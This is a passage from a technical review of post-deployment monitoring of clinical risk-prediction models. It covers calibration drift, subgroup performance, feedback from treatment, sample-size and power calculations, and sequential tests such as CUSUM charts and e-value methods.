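They also created artificial shifts by adding more patients from one hospital site. The aggregate scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings changed more. Averaging over diseases dilutes a decline just as averaging over patients does. If the AUC for one finding falls by 0.14 and the other 13 stay the same, the average falls by 0.01. But the scores for single findings were also very noisy, so anyone watching all 14 would see many meaningless swings.

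If the model read X-rays as well in April 2020 as it had in January, the AUC should have stayed steady despite the pandemic. Kore and colleagues say that tracking performance is not primarily meant to detect drift. Faulting the AUC would require evidence that the model had become worse in a way the AUC did not reflect. Their data can't show whether this happened, because none of the 14 findings was COVID-19 itself, software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and the only check related to calibration was the Brier score, an average of squared errors.

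Hospitals often estimate a model's performance from a small sample of cases that experts label by hand. If a hospital keeps drawing that sample with last year's mix of patients, it can miss a decline in performance for a growing group. Monitoring the model's inputs as well would show that the mix has changed and that the sample needs updating.

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) looked more directly at whether drift affected decisions. The researchers trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at a community hospital and a heart and diabetes centre in Germany, then tested them on later years up to 2021. No AUC differed significantly between years. At the community hospital, however, the calibration curves for sepsis and delirium moved away from the diagonal at higher predicted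 risks. The curve for kidney injury did not, even when the researchers cut its data down or lowered its event rate to match delirium. They suspect the labels are the reason, because sepsis and delirium were identified from discharge codes, which change with coding policy, while kidney injury was identified from standard criteria based on laboratory values.

The researchers then compared net benefit across years and found no significant difference, so they concluded that the calibration shifts had not affected the models' clinical usefulness. The alert rates make this less reassuring. At the community hospital, the sepsis model flagged 11.9% of patients in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021, although 1.7% had sepsis in both years and the AUC only fell from 0.963 to 0.956. Even if the model had caught every case, its PPV would have been only 14% in 2018 and 10% in 2021.

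Net benefit penalizes false alerts only lightly here because the alert threshold was about 2.7%, which treats one true alert as worth about 36 false ones. At that ratio, the extra 5.3 alerts per 100 patients reduce net benefit as much as missing about 0.15 sepsis cases per 100 patients, or 9% of all cases. A comparison of yearly data could easily miss a loss of that size. The researchers had also chosen the threshold to balance the false positive and false negative rates, not by asking clinicians how many false alerts they would accept. The net benefit result is therefore weak evidence that staff would not have noticed the difference.

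### What a steady Brier score can hide

Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, followed a tool that predicts whether a blood culture will be positive. It is meant to help emergency physicians avoid ordering cultures for patients at low risk. The tool ran for a year in the records system at Amsterdam UMC, covering 3,035 patient visits, with its predictions hidden from physicians. The AUC averaged 0.78, within the range of the original validations, even though 328 patients had COVID-19 and the training data included no patients with the disease. Neither the AUC nor the Brier score triggered an alarm on the monthly control charts.

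The authors concluded from the stable Brier score of 0.10 that the tool was "well-calibrated". The Brier score is the average of

(predicted risk − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the culture is positive and 0 if it is not, so lower is better. Positive cultures made up 13.4% of the total. Predicting 13.4% for every patient would therefore score 0.134 × 0.866 = 0.116, without distinguishing any patient from another. A score that looks close to zero is thus only about 14% better than no model at all.

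A Brier score of 0.10 also doesn't establish good calibration. If the tool's scores are normally distributed with equal variances among patients with positive and negative cultures, a perfectly calibrated model with an AUC of 0.78 would have a Brier score of about 0.099. The score would be about 0.102 if all the predicted odds were 50% too high and about 0.101 if they were a third too low, and all three values round to 0.10. Underestimating risk is the more worrying error in a tool for deciding who can safely go without a culture, because a patient with a true risk of 10% would appear to have a risk of 7%. The tool may well have been calibrated, but only a calibration curve, or an intercept and slope, could have shown it.

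A stable Brier score doesn't show that a model is still well calibrated, because the score also depends on how common the outcome is. When the outcome becomes less common, the score tends to fall, but the resulting overprediction raises it, and the two effects can roughly cancel. Something like this happened in *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, which applied a 2016 model of severe tooth loss to later years of a US health survey. The Brier score was 0.085 in 2020 and 0.090 in 2024. But the ratio of observed to predicted cases fell from 1.01 in 2016, when the predicted total was almost exactly right, to 0.79 in 2024, when the model predicted about a quarter too many cases.

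The absence of alarms in Amsterdam is also limited evidence that performance held steady. Each month had about 250 visits and 34 positive cultures, and the monthly AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. Because the control limits depend on this scatter, the charts could rule out a collapse but not a modest decline.

### Subgroups over ten years

None of these studies tracked groups of patients separately. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) did so in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, using data from 1.74 million operations at VA hospitals. They trained models on data from 2013 to predict unplanned readmission, death and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then calculated each model's performance by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

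The readmission model had the largest overall decline of the three, while the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%. Its accuracy and calibration gaps between Black and White patients stayed broadly stable, so the overall metrics captured most of the change in performance for both groups. They did not capture how performance changed by sex. The model started out more accurate for women than for men, and this gap widened over the decade, as it did in the other two models.

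The pneumonia model shows why monitoring only the gap between groups is not enough. Its calibration worsened among men and held steady among women, which narrowed the calibration gap and made the model look fairer. Over the same years, the accuracy gap between men and women widened. Accuracy also fell faster for Black patients than for White patients.

Davis and colleagues also recalibrated the models whenever calibration in the whole population worsened. After six updates, the readmission model's overall accuracy and calibration were at least as good as at the start, and the accuracy gap between men and women was back near its original size. But the updates improved calibration more for men than for women, and they lowered the model's overall sensitivity below its starting level. In the pneumonia model, the updates did not close the accuracy gap that had opened between Black and White patients.

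These findings are exploratory. The researchers tested many trends without correcting for multiple comparisons, although they used a stricter significance level of 0.01. Some patient groups were small even in a national health system, and they would be far smaller at a single hospital. Women accounted for about 3,700 operations a quarter, and the researchers left out every racial group except Black and White patients because the numbers were too small.

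### When treatment changes the outcomes

Clinicians may also have distorted some of these figures by acting on the predictions, as in the earlier example of follow-up visits that prevent readmissions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same problem in a model that appears to overestimate risk for patients with sepsis when treatment works.

The effect extends beyond calibration. In the earlier hospital example, half of the patients have a 5% risk of readmission and half have a 35% risk, and the model predicts both correctly. If follow-up visits halve readmissions in the high-risk group, to 17.5%, the model's AUC falls from 0.73 to 0.66, its PPV from 0.35 to 0.175, its calibration slope from 1 to 0.60 and its intercept from 0 to −0.76. The NPV stays the same because unflagged patients receive the same care as before. Four of the five metrics make the model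 look worse, although it is as good as before and its patients are better off.

Kopanitsa's Systems A and B, the two that prompted action most directly, show a similar pattern. Ward teams reviewed a list of System A's high-risk patients, and System B sent alerts in real time. Their slopes fell by 0.30, compared with 0.17 and 0.14 in the other two systems. Successful treatment could therefore explain some of the apparent decline. Acting on the predictions could also have the opposite effect in System A, because being on the list might itself lead to a transfer to intensive care, the outcome the system predicts. Kopanitsa acknowledges this kind of feedback but did not model it.

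Good figures can be misleading too. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes models that harm patients and still discriminate well after deployment. Suppose staff assume that patients in the high-risk group will be readmitted anyway and stop offering them rehabilitation. If that group's readmission rate then rises from 35% to 50%, the AUC rises from 0.73 to 0.78.

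Causal methods can correct for some of this, but how well they work depends on what else has changed. In the hardest case described in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, patients without alerts also start to receive the treatment, for instance because the standard of care has changed. The hospital then has to separate the model's influence from everything else that affects who gets treated.

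Feedback cannot explain all the calibration drift, however. In the kidney-injury study, Davis and colleagues built their models from old records, so no clinician had acted on the predictions, yet calibration still deteriorated while discrimination held. Kopanitsa's four systems are closer to what a hospital would monitor, but they give less clear evidence that the two measures can change separately, because their figures mix the models' errors with the effects of the care the predictions prompted.

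## How many patients does each target need?

Every metric varies by chance from one batch of patients to the next, and monitoring can only detect changes that stand out from this variation. In the blood-culture study at Amsterdam UMC, for instance, a tool with a constant true AUC of 0.78 would have a measured AUC between 0.68 and 0.88 in 95% of months, which is close to the range the study found.

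The standard error measures this scatter. About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. The examples below use a well-calibrated readmission model with an AUC of 0.80, applied to 1,000 patients, 90 of whom (9%) return within 30 days. A subgroup with a tenth of the patients and the same event rate has 100 patients and nine events. Where a calculation needs the distribution of scores, we assume it is normal, with equal variance, both among patients who return and among those who do not.

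### Standard errors for 1,000 patients

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give this formula for an AUC of A, with n₁ patients who return and n₀ who do not:

SE(AUC)² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀)

Q₁ is the probability that two random patients who return both have higher scores than a random patient who does not, and Q₂ is the probability that one random patient who returns has a higher score than two random patients who do not. Hanley and McNeil approximate them by Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Here Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711, so the numerator is 0.16 + 2.37 + 64.64 = 67.17. Dividing by 90 × 910 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.029.

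The third term makes up 96% of the total. It has n₀ in both the numerator and denominator, and these nearly cancel, so the standard error depends almost entirely on the number of events. With 10,000 patients but still 90 events, the standard error would be 0.028.

Hanley and McNeil's approximation tends to overestimate the standard error. A later formula by Newcombe replaces both n₁ and n₀ in the numerator with half the total sample size, and gives 0.024. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, simulated 10,000 data sets with about 1,000 patients and 100 events each, and found a standard error of 0.022 for the AUC. For that case, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives 0.027 and Newcombe's gives 0.023.

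The observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) is the number of events divided by the sum of the predicted risks. Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, use the standard error of its logarithm, where φ is the event rate and O the number of events:

SE(ln O/E) = √((1 − φ) / O)

With 90 events, the standard error of the log observed-to-expected ratio is √(0.91/90) = 0.10, so the 95% interval around a ratio of 1 runs from 0.82 to 1.22. In the subgroup with nine events, the interval runs from 0.54 to 1.87. If the model predicts a rate of 9% in that subgroup and nine of the 100 patients return, the true rate could be from about 5% to 17%.

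For the calibration intercept and slope, each patient contributes information p(1 − p), where p is the risk. Let w be the average of p(1 − p), and V the variance of the predicted log-odds with each patient weighted by p(1 − p). Then

SE(intercept) = 1 / √(N × w)

SE(slope) = 1 / √(N × w × V)

The second is a rearrangement of the formula that Riley and colleagues use. In the example, w is 0.070 and V is 1.21, which gives 0.12 for the intercept and 0.11 for the slope. The slope depends on V because it compares patients at high and low predicted risk, and a model that gives everyone similar risks offers little to compare. A hospital that knows only its event rate and AUC can use a shortcut from Pavlou and colleagues, in which z is the normal score for the AUC (0.84 for an AUC of 0.80):

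SE(slope)² ≈ [1 / (2φ(1 − φ)z²) + 2] / N

This gives 0.10, which is slightly too low, as it was in their simulations at this AUC. The slope is very hard to estimate for weak models. At an event rate of 10%, Pavlou and colleagues calculate that achieving a standard error of 0.15 requires 510 patients if the AUC is 0.80 and 2,020 if it is 0.64.

PPV is a simple proportion, so its standard error comes from the binomial distribution:

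SE(PPV) = √(PPV × (1 − PPV) / number flagged)

At the 20% threshold, the model flags about 115 of the 1,000 patients, and 38 of them return. The PPV is 0.33, with a standard error of 0.044. The NPV's standard error is smaller, at 0.008, because it is calculated from 885 unflagged patients, but flagging patients at random would lower the NPV by only 0.03.

| Metric | True value | 95% interval, 1,000 patients | 95% interval, subgroup of 100 |
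|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| O/E | 1 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 0.54 to 1.87 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −0.23 to 0.23 | −0.74 to 0.74 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.79 to 1.21 | 0.33 to 1.67 |
| PPV | 0.33 | 0.25 to 0.42 | 0.06 to 0.61 |

The AUC's standard error in the subgroup is 0.09. With a tenth as many patients, each standard error is about √10, or 3.2, times as large. The subgroup figures are rough because these formulas are less reliable with so few events.

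### Riley's criteria, in patients and weeks

For years, the usual advice was to base sample size on the number of events. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six models on repeated samples from a large data set and recommended at least 100 events, ideally 200 or more. But the same number of events can be enough for one metric and too few for another. *External validation of clinical prediction models* simulated validations of a model for deep vein thrombosis with about 100 events each. The 95% interval was on average 0.09 wide for the AUC and 0.46 for the calibration slope.

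Riley and colleagues instead calculate a separate sample size for each of O/E, the calibration slope, the AUC and net benefit, then take the largest. The user chooses how wide each 95% interval may be and supplies the expected event rate, AUC, distribution of predicted risks and decision threshold. Their 2021 paper applies this method to a model of heart valve failure with an event rate of 1.8%. O/E needed 909 patients, the AUC 4,252, net benefit 6,443 and the slope 9,835. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) does the same for a model of deterioration in COVID-19 patients, 43% of whom deteriorated. The AUC for this model needed 347 patients and the slope 949.

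The slope requires the most patients in both examples, but this depends partly on the interval widths chosen. The interval for the slope was 0.2 wide in the 2021 paper and 0.3 wide in the 2024 paper. In the COVID-19 example, narrowing it from 0.3 to 0.2 would have raised the requirement from 949 patients to 2,137. For O/E, the recommendation is to choose a width based on the error it allows in absolute risk. At an event rate of 9%, a width of 0.4 corresponds to an error of about two percentage points either way.

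The next table applies these criteria to the readmission model. For the AUC, it uses Newcombe's formula, as Riley and colleagues do. *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size when externally validating* (Shah, De Wolf and colleagues, 2026) derives the version used here, which can be solved directly for the sample size. It gives 920 patients, whereas Hanley and McNeil's formula would give 1,260. Riley's criteria don't include PPV, so its row uses the binomial formula. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* covers measures that, like PPV, depend on a threshold.

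Suppose that each week a small hospital discharges 50 patients the model has scored, and a large one discharges 500. The waiting times include the 30 days before the last patient's outcome is known.

| Metric and width of its 95% interval | Patients | Large hospital | Small hospital | Small hospital, 10% subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, 0.1 | 920 | 6 weeks | 23 weeks | 188 weeks |
| O/E, 0.4 | 1,000 | 6 weeks | 24 weeks | 204 weeks |
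| Standardised net benefit (net benefit divided by event rate), 0.2 | 1,470 | 7 weeks | 34 weeks | 298 weeks |
| Calibration slope, 0.3 | 2,000 | 8 weeks | 44 weeks | 404 weeks |
| PPV, 0.1 | 2,950 | 10 weeks | 63 weeks | 594 weeks |

To reach the same precision for a subgroup that makes up 10% of its patients, the large hospital would have to wait as long as the small one waits for an estimate across all its patients. The small hospital would need almost four years for the subgroup's O/E and almost eight for its slope. The models that Kopanitsa followed changed within two years, so eight years of data would mix patients from before and after a change. The small hospital therefore has to accept a wider interval, or pool its data with other hospitals and assume that the model fails in the same way at all of them.

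All these numbers depend on guesses about the model's true performance. In *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) replace each single guess with a range of plausible values. An analyst can then require, for example, a 90% chance that the interval will be narrow enough, and can set the same requirement within minority subgroups. They also argue that precision is the wrong aim for net benefit, because net benefit is used to choose between using the model, treating everyone and treating no one. In their COVID-19 case study, sample sizes based on the value of making that choice correctly were considerably smaller than those needed for precise calibration.

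*A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also addresses fairness, but it covers developing or updating models. A hospital would need it if it decided to refit its model after an alarm.

### Why a calibration curve needs more data than an intercept

The calibration intercept is a single number estimated from all 1,000 patients, on the assumption that the predicted log-odds are wrong by the same amount at every level of risk. A flexible calibration curve doesn't require that assumption, so its height at a given predicted risk depends mostly on patients with similar predictions.

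About 98 of the 1,000 patients have a predicted risk between 15% and 25%. If 20% of them return, the 95% interval for their true rate runs from 12% to 28%. For a patient with a predicted risk of 20%, the intercept's interval runs from 17% to 24%. The hospital would need more than four times as many patients to estimate the risk at the threshold that precisely using only patients with similar predictions. A smoothed curve also uses some information from patients with less similar predictions, so it does somewhat better.

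The 2024 paper shows this scatter in simulated calibration curves for the COVID-19 model, each based on a sample from a population in which the model's predictions were exactly right. With 100 patients, the observed risk at a prediction of 90% ranged from about 60% to 100%. With 949 patients, the curves still spread over 5 to 15 percentage points in most regions. Riley and colleagues suggest simulating such curves in advance to check that they are close enough together, at least around the decision threshold.

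The intercept is more precise only because it assumes more, so it can miss errors that cancel out between high and low risks.

### Precision and power

Power depends on the standard error of the estimate and on how far the failure moves the metric. A change has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the power) to have an 80% chance of being detected in a single two-sided test at the 5% level. It has to be larger if the test is repeated as outcomes arrive.

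With 1,000 patients and a standard error of 0.029, the AUC would have to fall by 0.08 to be detected. Pavlou and colleagues, using a one-sided test and an event rate of 10%, found that 1,000 patients were enough to detect a difference of 0.063 from an AUC of 0.72, but that detecting a difference of 0.03 took over 4,500. In the readmission example, it would take about 64,000 patients to detect a fall of 0.01, which Kopanitsa saw in every system except D in the first six months. Detecting the same difference between two periods' AUCs takes more patients, because both estimates vary. Hanley and McNeil calculate that distinguishing an AUC of 0.90 from one of 0.825 with 80% power takes 176 people with the disease and 176 without in each sample.

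More patients do not help if the failure leaves the metric unchanged. The software fault described earlier, which doubles everyone's predicted odds, does not change the AUC, so a test of the AUC raises an alarm 5% of the time, its false alarm rate, whether it uses 1,000 patients or a million. The calibration intercept, however, moves to −0.69, which is almost six standard errors from zero with 1,000 patients. About 230 patients, including 21 who return, are enough to detect this change with 80% power, so the small hospital could detect the fault in nine weeks.

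Riley's criteria give the number of patients needed to estimate each metric precisely, not how quickly the metric will reveal a failure. The readmission model needs 920 patients for a precise estimate of the AUC and 2,000 for the calibration slope, but a fault that flattens the slope and barely lowers the AUC may still show up sooner in the slope.

### The price of testing many subgroups

Subgroups are small, and a hospital usually wants to test several of them. Ten independent tests at the 5% significance level have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the ten is run at 0.5%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) applies this correction when it compares each subgroup with all the other patients.

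The stricter level requires more patients if power is to stay the same, and *Selecting a sample size for studies with repeated measures* describes building it into each sample-size calculation. The required number is proportional to the square of the sum of two normal scores, one for the test and one for the power. The first rises from 1.96 to 2.81, while the second stays at 0.84 for 80% power:

(2.81 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² = 1.7

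Each subgroup therefore needs about 1.7 times as many patients. If the hospital keeps the original number, the power of each test drops from 80% to about 50%. The multiple rises slowly with more tests, to 2.2 for 50 tests and 2.4 for 100. The correction is stricter than necessary when subgroups overlap, as women and people over 75 do.

The small size of the subgroup increases the number of patients needed far more. If predicted odds double only in a subgroup that makes up 10% of patients, and the hospital tests ten subgroups, it needs about 390 patients in that subgroup, or 3,900 in total. That takes 12 weeks at the large hospital and 83 weeks at the small one.

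A subgroup test may find no disparity because it had too few events. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, examined this using synthetic patients, for whom they knew the true disparities. They argue that missed cases matter most in readmission, because a patient wrongly judged low-risk goes home without support. The share of returning patients whom the model flags can only be estimated from those who return. In the readmission example, it is 0.43, with a standard error of 0.05 overall and 0.16 in the subgroup with nine events. Across 15 ways of dividing patients, Roy and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.56 between the size of the gap in error rates and how often that gap was statistically significant. When they divided each gap by the smallest gap its test could reliably detect, the correlation rose to 0.78. *KAISEN* covers only synthetic data, but *A statistical framework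 for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) also recommends that audits report the power of each subgroup test and the correction for multiple testing.

Subgroup testing can still require fewer patients when the model fails in only one subgroup. In the earlier example, the PPV fell from 30% to 15% in a subgroup with a tenth of the flagged patients, which lowered the overall PPV only to 28.5%. Detecting that overall fall with 80% power takes about 7,300 flagged patients. A test within the subgroup takes 64 flagged patients there, or 640 in total. With a Bonferroni correction for ten subgroups, the total rises to about 1,120, still less than a sixth of the number needed to detect the overall fall. This only works if the subgroup where the model failed is one of the ten tested.

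## How can calibration be tested as outcomes arrive?

The sample sizes above are for a single test, but a hospital that monitors a model will want to repeat the test as more outcomes come in. Ebrahim (2026), in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*, simulated repeated testing of a well-calibrated model. Testing ten times at the 5% level raised the chance of at least one false alarm to 21%. This is lower than the 40% expected from ten independent tests because each test included all the earlier patients.

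Testing at 0.5% on each look brought the false-alarm rate down to 3.0%. This is stricter than the 5% the hospital was willing to accept, because splitting it equally across looks ignores their overlap. The hospital also has to decide on the number of looks in advance, because after the tenth it has none of the 5% left to assign to further tests.

### Testing ten risk groups at once

Ebrahim's test, EDGE, sorts patients into ten groups by predicted risk and compares the number of events in each group, O, with the sum of the predicted risks, E:

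r = (O − E) / √V

For each group of patients, r is the number who return minus the number expected to return, divided by √V. V is the sum of p(1 − p) over the group, where p is each patient's predicted risk. If 100 patients each have a predicted risk of 10% and 16 of them return, r is (16 − 10)/√9 = 2. If the model is calibrated, each r has roughly a standard normal distribution.

The older Hosmer–Lemeshow test squares the ten values and adds them up, which spreads its statistical power over every pattern the values could form, including jagged ones. EDGE measures only how closely the values follow four smooth shapes: a constant, a tilt, a bend and a double bend. To monitor a model, the hospital fixes the boundaries between groups in advance and keeps a few running sums for each group, so it can add a new patient without going back to old records.

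In Ebrahim's simulation, the test detected a calibration slope of 0.8 in 99% of runs after 2,000 patients. For the readmission model, the formula used earlier gives the slope a standard error of 0.077 with 2,000 patients, so even a test of the slope alone would have only about 74% power to detect a slope of 0.8. That test would need about 5,400 patients to reach 99% power.

The running sums also start on the day of deployment, so after two good years and one bad month they mostly reflect the good years. Ebrahim suggests restarting them every month or quarter to follow drift. At 50 patients a week, the small hospital has 650 patients in a quarter. With that many patients, a single test of the slope at the 5% level would detect a fall to 0.8 about 32% of the time.

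With a very large sample, by contrast, a test for perfect calibration will raise an alarm about errors too small to affect care, because no model is perfectly calibrated. Ebrahim fitted a model of 30-day readmission to half of a cohort of 69,987 patients with diabetes and tested it on the other half. The calibration slope was 0.85 and EDGE rejected calibration, yet the predictions were off by less than one percentage point for nine patients in ten.

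In this cohort, the model overestimated risk for the tenth of patients at highest risk, predicting 16.9% on average when 15.2% returned, and underestimated it by up to 1.5 points for patients with predictions between 7% and 11%. Most of the test statistic came from the nonlinear terms, and a version of the test limited to the intercept and slope did not reject calibration.

### A CUSUM for a chosen error

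The calibration CUSUM of Franck and colleagues updates after every patient or small batch, but the user first has to choose which error it should detect. The chart describes errors with a two-parameter function that turns a predicted risk p into an actual risk:

g(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

On the log-odds scale, this is ln δ + γL, so ln δ and γ correspond to the intercept and slope of the logistic fit described earlier. A calibrated model has δ = γ = 1, and doubled odds correspond to δ = 2.

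Suppose the hospital wants to detect doubled odds. For each patient, the chart compares how probable the outcome was under doubled odds with how probable it was under the model's own prediction:

increment = ln(probability of the outcome under the chosen error / probability under calibration)

| Predicted risk | Actual risk if the odds are doubled | Increment if the patient returns | Increment if not |
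|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | +0.64 | −0.05 |
| 20% | 33% | +0.51 | −0.18 |
| 50% | 67% | +0.29 | −0.41 |

As in the basic CUSUM, the increments are added up and the total cannot fall below zero, but each increment now also depends on the patient's predicted risk. A low-risk patient's return is stronger evidence that the predictions are too low than a high-risk patient's return. For patients with a predicted risk of 20%, the average increment is −0.04 if the model is right and +0.05 if the true odds are double the predicted odds.

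If the odds have halved instead, the average increment is −0.11, and the chart stays near zero even though the model is failing. Franck and colleagues show this with a model that sorts photographs into vehicles and animals. They left birds and planes out of its training data, then introduced them after 3,500 images. The two charts set for event rates above the predictions and for overly extreme predictions raised an alarm, one of them after 33 more images, but the two set for the opposite errors never did. A hospital that doesn't know which error to expect can run all four charts, but must then allow for false alarms from each.

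Setting a chart to detect an error of a given size makes it tolerate some smaller errors. In the readmission example, the average increment of a chart set for doubled odds stays negative until the actual odds are about 1.4 times the predicted odds. Errors below that level therefore tend to go unnoticed for a long time, which may be what the hospital wants. The simulations cover only charts set for the error that occurred, so they don't show how much a poor choice of size would delay detection.

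The control limit also has to adapt, because a run of patients with unusual predictions changes how much the statistic varies by chance. At each time point, the procedure simulates thousands of sets of outcomes, assuming the current predictions are correct. It adds the resulting increments to simulated chart values that have stayed below the limit so far, then sets the new limit so that only a small share of the results, such as 0.5%, exceed it. The chance of a false alarm is then about the same at every time point, whatever the mix of patients.

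With a false alarm rate of 0.5% a day, a hospital would get a false alarm about every 200 days. To keep the chance of a false alarm in a year to 5%, it would need a daily rate of about 0.014%. On average, fewer than one of 5,000 simulated values would lie above a limit set for that rate, so the hospital would need to simulate many more.

With the 0.5% rate and one prediction at a time, the charts took an average of 28 to 43 observations to detect odds or slopes that had halved or doubled. Detection would take longer for the readmission model. The simulated predictions were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives an average p(1 − p) of 0.167. The readmission model's average is 0.070, so each of its patients provides less than half as much information about the intercept.

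Data errors can also trigger some of these charts. No patient can add more than 0.69 to a chart for doubled odds, but on a chart for a slope of 0.5, a patient with a predicted risk of 0.1% who returns adds 3.4. That prediction might be so low only because someone mistyped a laboratory value. Ebrahim found a similar weakness in the standard test of the intercept and slope. When 10 records in 1,000 had a predictor with the wrong sign and four times its true size, that test gave false alarms 16% of the time, compared with 8% for EDGE. Patients with such records do receive wrong predictions, but the remedy is to check data entry rather than recalibrate the model.

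### A guarantee for unlimited looks

Error budgets and control limits both have to account for how long monitoring will last, but methods based on e-values do not. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be thought of as the payout from a one-dollar bet against that hypothesis.

A $1 bet on a patient with a predicted 20% risk of returning might pay $1.67 if the patient returns and $0.83 if not. If the prediction is right, the average payout is 0.2 × 1.67 + 0.8 × 0.83 = $1. If the true risk is 33%, the average payout is $1.11. A gambler who starts with $1 and stakes everything on each new patient has a fortune equal to the product of the payouts. For a false alarm rate of 5%, the alarm goes off when the fortune reaches 1/0.05, or $20.

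Suppose the model's probabilities are right and many gamblers each start with $1 and stop if they reach $20. Their bets are fair at best, so their average fortune can't rise above $1. If more than 5% of them reached $20, those winners alone would bring the average above $1, so at most 5% can ever reach it. This result, Ville's inequality, holds however many bets they make and however often someone checks, so the hospital can check after every patient for as long as it uses the model.

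The calibration CUSUM's increments are the logarithms of the payouts in this example. Unlike the example, the CUSUM has a floor at zero, which is equivalent to topping a gambler back up to $1 whenever they fall below it. With unlimited top-ups, a gambler eventually reaches any target, so a CUSUM with a fixed limit will eventually give a false alarm. Its designer can only choose how long that takes on average.

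*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) introduces PITMonitor, which uses e-values to detect a change in calibration. Since nobody knows when a change will come, PITMonitor divides the initial dollar among bets that start at different times. Half goes to the bet that starts at the first observation, a sixth to the one that starts at the second, a twelfth to the one that starts at the third, and so on. The bet that starts at observation 1,000 gets about a millionth of a dollar. To reach $20 by itself, it needs about 5.6 times as many equally informative observations as a bet that starts with the full dollar.

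The bets concern the probability integral transform. For a numerical outcome such as length of stay, the model predicts a whole distribution, and the transform is the share of that distribution below the value that occurs. In a calibrated model, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. PITMonitor ranks each new share among all those so far. Every rank is equally likely as long as the distribution of the shares stays the same, even if it is uneven, so PITMonitor doesn't check whether the shares are spread evenly.

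PITMonitor therefore isn't meant to raise an alarm about a model whose predictions have been too high since its first day. This is useful if the hospital has measured the model's existing calibration error and accepted it, because staff are then alerted only to changes. If nobody checked calibration locally before launch, a badly calibrated model could stay in use indefinitely without an alarm. PITMonitor can also raise an alarm when calibration improves.

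Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 synthetic data streams per scenario. Each stream had 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after it. The table shows the average delay in detecting the change, measured in observations, for PITMonitor and for ADWIN, an established drift detector.

| Kind of change | PITMonitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting all inputs | 77 | 27 |
| Gradual, affecting all inputs | 189 | 27 |
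| Local, spreading in three steps | 1,919 | 115 |

In every scenario, PITMonitor detected the change in 96.2% of streams and gave a false alarm before it in the other 3.8%. ADWIN did better on every measure in this test, detecting the change in 99.1% of streams and giving false alarms in 0.9%. However, ADWIN's false alarm rate is known only for 2,500 observations, whereas PITMonitor's 5% limit applies however long monitoring continues. Under default settings, the Page–Hinkley test gave false alarms in 99.6% of streams. Its statistic is mathematically equivalent to a CUSUM, as Franck and colleagues explain, so a CUSUM chart can be useless if its settings don't suit the data.

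At a hospital with 50 patients a week, the 1,919-patient delay under local change would last almost nine months, which would be a serious problem. A long stable period makes detection even harder, because PITMonitor learns how to bet from past ranks and needs time to adjust. New observations also join the pool used for ranking, so the evidence of a change gradually fades. Farran suggests periodically resetting what the method has learned, but a hospital that restarted the whole procedure would also start a new 5% error budget.

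No experiment in the paper used clinical data or a yes-or-no outcome. Readmission has only two possible values, so the transform would need a random component to spread them between 0 and 1, which would add noise.

### A nausea model during the pandemic

In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) applied a CUSUM chart to hospital data and accounted for treatments that change the outcome. The chart uses only patients who received standard care, because no extra treatment altered their outcomes. These patients mostly have low predicted risks, so their AUC differs from the AUC for all patients and shifts whenever clinicians start to rely more on the model. Calibration is easier to recover from this group because it compares patients with the same predicted risk.

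This works if, among patients with the same prediction, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. It can also work if clinicians use information that the hospital doesn't record, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 20% would return 20% of the time without extra visits, but clinicians give extra visits to the frailest, so only 15% of the others return. If the underlying risk rises by five points, the rate among the others rises from 15% to 20%, and the chart can still detect the change.

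The chart adds up differences between outcomes and expected risks. A patient with an expected risk of 20% adds 0.8 if they return and subtracts 0.2 if they stay well. A second sum weights these differences by the model's prediction, which makes it sensitive to changes in slope. The statistic combines the absolute values of both sums, so the user doesn't have to choose a direction in advance, and takes the largest result over all possible starting points. The expected risks can come from the model or, if its initial calibration is uncertain, from a curve fitted to the first patients.

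The researchers trained a random forest on records from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery. The full data set had 2,434 patients from the University of California, San Francisco. They used 200 patients to estimate the model's initial calibration, then monitored it from mid-December 2019 as if the model were in use. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020, and its shape suggested that the change began in May, around half a year earlier.

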